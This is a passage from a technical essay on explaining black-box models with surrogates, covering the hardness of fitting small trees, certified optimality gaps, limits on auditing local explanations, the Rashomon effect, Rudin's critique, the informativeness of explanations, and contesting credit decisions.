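| No polynomial-time algorithm always finds the smallest tree, even with queries | NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithm | Unaffected |
| The same task takes at least about 2^√n steps | ETH | Lost its support |
| No polynomial-time algorithm learns small trees from random examples alone | A lattice problem is hard | Unaffected |

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) lists the query result under an assumption about the exponential-time hardness of SAT, the general form of 3-SAT. But the first row needs only the weaker assumption in the table. The second row follows from the same proof, which turns an algorithm for roughly n² features into one for SAT problems of size n.

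Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that a claim can still be true after losing its support. A much faster tree-finding algorithm would still be astonishing. If one took 2^(n^0.1) steps, the proof by Koch and colleagues would turn it into a SAT algorithm that takes roughly 2^(n^0.2) steps, far fewer than OpenAI's algorithm takes.

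The third row comes from *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026). The lattice problem, learning with errors, is to distinguish slightly inaccurate linear equations from random ones, and much of modern cryptography assumes that it is hard. Vardi shows that if it is hard enough, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every black box that has N features and is equivalent to a tree with at most N leaves, whatever the distribution of the examples. This holds even if the algorithm may return a different kind of model, so someone who has only a list of past decisions may be unable to predict new ones, let alone explain them.

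The refutation does not make tree-fitting software any faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the solvers people already use. He also notes that it is still unknown whether P equals NP, and therefore whether NP-hard problems like these have polynomial-time algorithms.

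### Proving that a surrogate is near-optimal

Anyone can check a tree's error on a sample by counting its mistakes, but proving that no other tree does much better requires a lower bound on the error of every tree under the complexity limit. Some solvers prove such a bound and compare it with an upper bound, the error of the best tree found so far. The difference between the two bounds is the certified gap.

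The bank's three-leaf tree disagrees with the network on 900 of 10,000 applications. The solver groups all three-leaf trees by their first split. After that split, only one of the two branches can split again. The solver relaxes this rule and lets both branches split, which makes the calculation easier and can't raise the minimum number of disagreements. If the relaxed trees that split first on age still have at least 950 disagreements (an invented figure), the solver can discard every three-leaf tree that starts that way, because the bank's tree has only 900.

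Suppose the lowest figure among the remaining first questions is 860. Every three-leaf tree then has an error of at least 8.6 percent on the sample, and the bank's tree has an error of 9 percent. The certified gap is 0.4 percentage points, so the bank's tree is within ε = 0.01 of the best three-leaf tree on this sample, even if the solver never finds that best tree. This certificate establishes relative tolerance only if the candidate class contains no larger trees.

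If the 10,000 applications are a random sample from the region, Hoeffding's inequality extends the lower bound to the whole region. This requires no correction for the number of candidate trees, because the region's best three-leaf tree does not depend on which sample the analyst draws. The solver's bound covers all three-leaf trees, so this tree has an error of at least 8.6 percent on the sample. With 97.5 percent confidence, its error on the region is at most 1.36 points below its sample error, and therefore at least 7.24 percent.

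The solver used the sample to choose the bank's tree, so the analyst tests that tree on 10,000 new applications. If it again disagrees on 9 percent, its error on the region is at most 10.36 percent, also with 97.5 percent confidence. The tree is then within 3.12 points of the best on the region, with at least 95 percent confidence overall. She would need about 205,000 applications in each sample to bring this gap below one point with the same error rates.

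NP-hardness limits how quickly a solver can close the gap between its upper and lower bounds, but the bounds are valid whenever it stops. If a solver runs out of time with an upper bound of 9 percent and a lower bound of 2 percent, the analyst knows that the tree could be optimal or much worse than optimal.

### Checking explanations from outside

So far, the analyst could query the black box on any input. A group of refused applicants can only pool the decisions and explanations the bank gave them. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study what an auditor in this position can find out.

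In this setting, the auditor receives n randomly drawn inputs, the black box's yes-or-no answer to each, and a local explanation of each answer. An explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that should match the black box there. Its local loss is the share of inputs in the region on which the classifier and the black box disagree. The auditor sets a threshold γ and tries to estimate how many explanations have a local loss of at least γ. Unlike an average loss, this count can distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

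The difficulty depends on λ, the probability that a random input falls in the smallest region. If each explanation covers one applicant in a million and the group has pooled 10,000 decisions, a typical region contains only the applicant it was made for, so the group would see no contradiction even if the bank had invented the explanations.

Pooling weak evidence from many regions doesn't solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, for practically any continuous distribution of inputs, every auditing method fails at least a third of the time on some black box and set of explanations, unless n is at least of the order of 1/λ (the exact exponent is slightly below 1). The explanations in the proof are as simple as anchors. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe a method that succeeds with a number of decisions proportional to 1/λ, apart from logarithmic factors and a term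 that doesn't depend on λ.

Regions can shrink very quickly as features are added. In one of their examples, the inputs lie on three concentric spheres of almost equal radius, and the black box gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. For an input on the outer sphere, a linear explanation whose region is a ball either disagrees with the black box on at least a sixth of that region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all inputs, where d is the number of features. With the bank's twenty features, that bound is less than one input in a billion. For regions of that size and error margins of 0.01, the constants in the proof imply that even 84,000 decisions can be too few. With fifty features, even about 10¹⁸ decisions can be too few.

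These are worst cases, and an auditor may do better against a particular bank. Anchors for tabular data with few features can cover a reasonable share of the data, which makes them easier to check. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outsiders who see only decisions and explanations can't guarantee that a complex model's explanations are faithful, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

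An auditor who can submit her own inputs would avoid this obstacle, because she could place all her queries in the tiny region instead of waiting for applicants to fall into it. For any one explanation with a stated region, 738 random queries inside that region are enough to estimate the local loss to within 0.05, however small λ is.

Even faithful explanations may give an applicant no information about other cases unless the model's complexity is limited. Günther and colleagues show that this remains true for any finite number of explanations. If the bank stated such a limit, the claim would be about the whole model, and an auditor would have to check it too.

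## Does a surrogate that matches the outputs explain the model?

A surrogate can match a black box's outputs perfectly and still use the wrong feature, like the earlier surrogate that used income where the bank's network used home ownership. In the simplest case, the black box is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and x₁ = x₂ for every input in the region. A surrogate that returns x₂ then has zero error and is as simple as the black box.

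Any surrogate of the form ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂ also has zero error. With a = 5, the surrogate is 5x₁ − 4x₂, and someone who reads the weights will conclude that raising x₂ lowers the output. A limit of one non-zero weight excludes these mixtures but still allows x₁ alone or x₂ alone.

The features needn't be exactly equal. If both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the surrogate 0.99x₂ has an R² of 0.98 and a mean squared error of just under 0.02, so it meets an error tolerance of 0.02.

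Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss is within a relative tolerance ε of the best. Fossemò and colleagues' definition of an explanation uses essentially the same condition, so every model in the set that is simple enough counts as an explanation, even if these models explain the outputs differently.

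### How often do surrogates disagree?

Most research on the Rashomon effect concerns models fitted to true outcomes, not surrogates. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that equally good models can differ noticeably in which parts of an input they rely on, especially if they started training from different random weights. The number of near-optimal models is a poor guide to how much they disagree, since many models can make nearly the same predictions and a few can make very different ones.

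For surrogates, the best evidence comes from Zhou, Xu and Hooker's *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022). They trained a random forest on each of two medical data sets and kept it fixed. They then built a surrogate tree 100 times, each time with 1,000 new synthetic inputs, and counted how often the same structure appeared. Two trees have the same structure if they split on the same features in the same places, even if the cut-offs differ. They repeated the experiment with a test that adds queries, up to 100,000, until the choice of structure is stable. The table shows how often the most common structure appeared.

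| Surrogate and data | 1,000 queries | Up to 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-three tree, mammography | 44% | 100% |
| Depth-three tree, breast cancer | 11% | 94% |
| Rule list, mammography | 21% | 94% |
| Rule list, breast cancer | 33% | 100% |
| Formula, mammography | 66% | 83% |
| Formula, breast cancer | 48% | 95% |

With 1,000 queries, the most common breast cancer tree split first on the radius of the cell nuclei, while one of the next most common trees split first on their perimeter. The perimeter of a roughly round nucleus is about 2π times its radius, so these two features are almost as interchangeable as x₁ and x₂. For the mammography rule lists, the structure that was most common with more queries was only the third most common with 1,000.

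These percentages somewhat overstate the disagreement, because different trees can compute the same function. For example, an exact tree for exclusive-or can split first on either bit.

The number of queries needed to separate two candidates is about

2z²σ²/d²,

where d is the difference between their average losses, σ is the standard deviation of the difference on a single input, and z is 1.645 for a 5 percent risk of the opposite result in a repeat. Suppose exactly one of two trees matches the black box on 10 percent of inputs, and their fidelities differ by one percentage point. Then σ² is about 0.1, and the analyst needs about 5,400 queries. If the fidelities differ by a tenth of a point, she needs about 540,000.

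If two surrogates have equal losses, no number of queries from the same region is enough to choose between them. Even when the same surrogate is selected each time, the runner-up may be almost as good. *Approximation Trees* (2018), which describes an earlier method for stabilising surrogate trees, warns that our understanding of a black box may depend more on the sampled data than on the black box itself. A surrogate with high fidelity can also mislead readers about a model by replacing an objectionable feature with an acceptable one that is correlated with it.

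### Why not use a simple model from the start?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that surrogate explanations "must be wrong". A surrogate that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. One that matches on 90 percent of inputs is wrong on the other 10 percent, and a user who can't tell which inputs those are can't trust the explanation.

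Rudin considers it an important misconception that a surrogate with matching outputs must use the same features as the model. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depends on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

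A surrogate can match a black box's outputs on every available record and still give weight to a feature that the black box ignores. Suppose a black box returns h², where h is the number of previous offences. In the available records, h is 0, 1 or 2, and a certain group consists of exactly the people with two offences. Let r be 1 for members of the group and 0 for others. The linear surrogate h + 2r returns 0, 1 and 4, exactly as the black box does. It gives group membership a weight of 2 because a linear function of h alone can't match h² on these records, and 2r adds the missing 2 when h is 2.

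Rudin suggests calling surrogate models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. She reports that three rules about age and past offences predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 percent of those inputs, about 73 percent of questionnaires will contain at least one error. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set, but interpreting the results and correcting the data improved performance significantly.

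People who want a simple model of the world rather than of the black box should usually fit it to the true outcomes. Eshbaugh fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicted medical insurance costs. The surrogate's R² was 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the real costs. Against those same costs, the network's R² was 0.87, and that of an ordinary linear model fitted directly to them was 0.78.

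The gap of 0.11 is suspiciously large. For least-squares fits on the same data, it equals the part of the network's error that a linear correction would remove. The network leaves only 0.13 of the variance unexplained, so this correction would raise its R² to 0.98. The surrogate was probably not the exact least-squares fit on the test data, but no linear surrogate can predict the true values better than the best linear model on the same data. Training a surrogate on a network's outputs can help when the fitting method is imperfect and true labels are scarce, as with Craven and Shavlik's trees.

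### Replies to Rudin

People who want to understand a model often can't replace it. A refused applicant can't make the bank switch to three rules, and ProPublica could not redesign COMPAS. Rudin acknowledges that companies profit from keeping models secret, and sees policy as the only way around this. Until policy changes, outsiders may have to choose between an imperfect surrogate and no account of the model.

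The argument that explanations must be wrong also applies less well to local surrogates. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so a linear surrogate matches them exactly in a small enough ball around almost any input. The surrogate still can't replace the network, because it fails outside the ball.

An unreliable explanation doesn't show that the black box itself is unreliable. Huang and Grote (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that developers normally establish a model's reliability by testing it on known cases, which doesn't require them to understand it. This works only if future cases resemble the tested ones, and a readable model can make it easier to notice when they don't.

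In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's reasoning process, and argue that researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful one. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must differ from the model on some inputs, and any of these is a counterexample to strict faithfulness. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, since a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or in one part of the input space but not another. They add that researchers should check any claim that a method is "inherently interpretable". Attention weights, which show how strongly a language model draws on each word, were described as inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

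Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against letting people judge whether an explanation is faithful, because people can only judge whether it is plausible. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

A tolerance and a region provide a graded measure of fidelity, but only for outputs. Treating fidelity as a test of reasoning assumes that models with the same outputs reason in the same way. One program might compute exclusive-or by looking up the answer in a table, and another by adding the two bits and checking whether the total is odd. No query can distinguish them. A black-box surrogate can at best identify the function that a model computes, so finding the steps requires examining the model's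 internals.

### Breaking the correlation

Using x₂ in place of x₁ is a different kind of mistake, because the two functions differ outside the original region. If the analyst extends the region to inputs where the features are independent, with equal means and variances of 1, the surrogate x₂ has a mean squared error of 2 and an R² of −1, while the surrogate x₁ still has no error.

Lakkaraju and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for their method, ROPE. They prove that if the average error under each input's worst permitted shift is at most ε, then shifting one feature by a permitted amount changes the surrogate and the black box by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. Shifting x₁ by 0.5 changes the output of the black box x₁ by 0.5 but leaves the output of the surrogate x₂ unchanged, so ε must be at least 0.25, and an analyst who requires a smaller error will reject that surrogate.

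The value of the test depends on whether the new inputs could occur in practice. An applicant can have a high income and no home, but no cell nucleus has a large radius and a tiny perimeter. The forest's prediction for such a nucleus would show which feature the forest uses, but would never affect a patient. Which feature a model uses matters when the correlation might break in future, or when the law forbids using one of the features. An outsider who has only a list of past scores can't run the test.

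### What does an explanation rule out?

Günther and colleagues ask whether someone who receives a local explanation learns anything about the model's outputs on other inputs, and they do not address the model's true reasons for its outputs.

Let F be the class of functions that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees. Once she sees the prediction f(x₀) for a query x₀, only the functions in F that give the same output at x₀ remain possible. Günther and colleagues call this set F_predict. An explanation then narrows F_predict to F_explain, the set of functions for which the same explanation would be correct.

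The comparison between F_predict and F_explain uses n randomly drawn inputs and all the labelings, or combinations of outputs, that the functions in each set can produce on those inputs. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, F_predict allows a labeling of the drawn inputs that F_explain does not.

Suppose, for example, that the model has one feature, and the reader knows that it outputs yes above some cut-off and no below it. The model outputs yes at 0.5, and the explanation is that it would output no at 0.3. The prediction alone allows three labelings of the inputs 0.2 and 0.4: no-no, no-yes and yes-yes. The explanation rules out yes-yes, so it is informative. If the reader instead considers every function possible, all four labelings remain possible before and after the explanation.

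An explanation can exclude some functions and still leave the reader knowing nothing more about the model's outputs. The slope of a decision tree is zero at almost every input, so a reported slope of zero excludes only trees with a cut exactly at the query. Moving such a cut slightly leaves the outputs on any random sample unchanged. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but excludes nothing.

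The table gives the main results. A gradient is the list of slopes at the query, and SHAP divides the prediction among the features. An anchor is a rule, given with its precision, under which the answer usually stays the same. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different answer.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; all polynomials | functions whose slopes are limited and can't change abruptly; polynomials of limited degree and coefficients |
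| SHAP | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision below 100% | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision 100% | – | trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | trees of any depth; continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The negative results all rely on making small changes to a function. For gradients, the proof replaces any function g in F_predict with f inside a tiny ball around the query and joins the two smoothly. The new function has the same prediction and gradient as f at the query, and if the ball is small enough to contain none of the sampled inputs, it has the same outputs as g on all of them. Limiting the slopes doesn't prevent this, because they can still change abruptly. SHAP values depend only on the model's average output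 and its outputs on inputs that share at least one feature value with the query. Random inputs with continuous features almost never share one, so a deep enough tree can produce any outputs on the sample and still have the required SHAP values.

A nearest counterfactual is informative because every closer input must get the same answer as the query. Practical software searches for a close counterfactual but does not guarantee that it is the closest, so the result is less informative because a closer input might also get a different answer from the query.

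SHAP also fails in a version of the two-feature example where the functions are constant on each cell of a grid. It is informative if inputs are spread over the whole square, but uninformative if all inputs have x₁ = x₂ and the functions average zero. In the second case, the SHAP values depend on outputs where x₁ and x₂ differ, and no real input falls there.

The test is strict because it counts only what the reader can exclude with certainty. A reader who thinks wildly irregular functions are improbable may still learn something from an "uninformative" explanation. The test is also lenient, since an explanation passes even if it restricts the outputs only in a tiny neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient, and they don't object to using uninformative explanations as heuristics for debugging.

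### Publishing the region and the tolerance

Their test can also show whether a surrogate T becomes informative when the bank publishes it with a region A and a tolerance. Suppose the network's scores lie between 0 and 1, and the reader thinks the network could be any function with scores in that range.

If the bank guarantees a worst-case error of at most 0.05, the network's score at any x in A must lie between T(x) − 0.05 and T(x) + 0.05, whereas before the explanation it could have been anything from 0 to 1. If a random input has some chance of falling in A, a sample of one input is enough to show this narrower range, so the surrogate is informative. The surrogate also restricts decisions. With a limit of 20 percent, the network must refuse an applicant in A for whom T returns 27 percent, but it could approve or refuse one for whom T returns 22 percent. If k of n sampled inputs lie in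 A and have surrogate scores more than five percentage points from the limit, the number of possible labelings falls from 2ⁿ to at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Now suppose the bank guarantees only that the average gap over A is at most 0.05. This guarantee is consistent with any scores on any finite sample of new inputs. Let g equal T throughout A, except in a tiny ball around each sampled input, where g has whatever score we choose, and another around the query, where g has the known score. No gap can exceed 1, so if the balls together contain at most 5 percent of the inputs in A, the average gap is at most 0.05 and g satisfies the guarantee. The same argument works for any tolerance above zero, with smaller balls for smaller tolerances.

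This agrees with Günther and colleagues' theorem on anchors, which are constant surrogates with an average guarantee. In their proof, they also place small boxes around sampled inputs, then add disagreement elsewhere in the region because an anchor's precision is stated exactly. An anchor with 100 percent precision is informative and has a worst-case error of zero, except on a set of inputs with zero probability.

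The argument about averages requires continuous inputs, so that each ball can have as little probability as needed. If a region contains only ten inputs, all equally common, a disagreement rate of at most 10 percent allows at most one mismatch, which leaves only 11 of the 1,024 possible binary labelings.

An average guarantee is also useful for prediction. If T and the network make the same decision on 95 percent of inputs in A, T will correctly predict the network's decision for an applicant chosen at random from A 95 percent of the time. That rate may not hold when an applicant asks what would happen if she repaid €2,000, because she has not chosen that input at random.

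An average guarantee is informative if there is a limit on how fast the gap can change. Suppose a single feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the gap changes at a rate of at most M. If the gap is e at one point, the area under its graph includes at least a triangle with height e and base e/M. If this triangle fits inside the interval, the average gap is at least e²/(2M), so an average of at most δ means no gap exceeds √(2Mδ). With M = 2 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.2. Without a limit on the rate of change, random queries can support only average guarantees, so the bank must know something about its network's complexity before it can offer an informative guarantee.

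Even a worst-case error of zero doesn't show whether the model uses x₁ or x₂ if the two are equal for every input in A. A surrogate could then match every output in A using x₁ while the model uses x₂.

### Contesting a decision

An applicant refused by a bank may want to change her circumstances so that the bank approves her next time, or she may want to contest the refusal because she believes it was a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call the first aim recourse and the second contestability. They argue that LIME, anchors and counterfactuals give her weak grounds for contesting a decision.

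Suppose a LIME explanation implies that more debt lowers the predicted risk of default, but the applicant believes that, other things equal, debt should raise it. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if she is right, the model must be wrong somewhere near her application, provided that the altered copies lie nearby and vary each feature independently, and that the surrogate's mean squared error is smaller than the variance of its debt term. For example, if the weight is −0.01 per €1,000 and debt has a standard deviation of €3,000, the root mean squared error must be below 0.03.

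But most models make some errors, and the decision about this applicant could still be right. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence directly against that decision: the bank used incorrect facts about her, it ignored other facts that would have changed the decision, or equally good models give different results for her.

An applicant can use disagreement between possible black boxes to challenge a decision, whereas disagreement between surrogates makes an explanation less credible. Suppose the bank's training procedure could equally well have produced any of 100 models, of which 30 would approve her. A model chosen at random would be wrong with probability 0.7 if approval is correct given her features, and 0.3 if refusal is correct, so the chance of a wrong decision was at least 30 percent. This assumes that the facts about her are right and that the bank has no good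 reason to prefer the model it used.

An explanation alone does not let an applicant check the facts. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who is told that she has an "insufficient credit history" but can neither verify this nor compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Freiesleben and colleagues would let her see the data the bank used and submit a limited number of altered applications to the model. Huang and Grote also propose a limited number of queries, because they find counterfactual explanations inefficient at revealing errors in data or computation. With such access, an applicant could change her income but not her home ownership, and so test a surrogate that could not be refuted with the bank's own data.

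Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to these kinds of evidence. They concede that training several models, answering queries and considering extra evidence would be costly for lenders, and that queries might expose trade secrets. They question whether a lender that can't support people who want to contest its decisions should automate those decisions at all.
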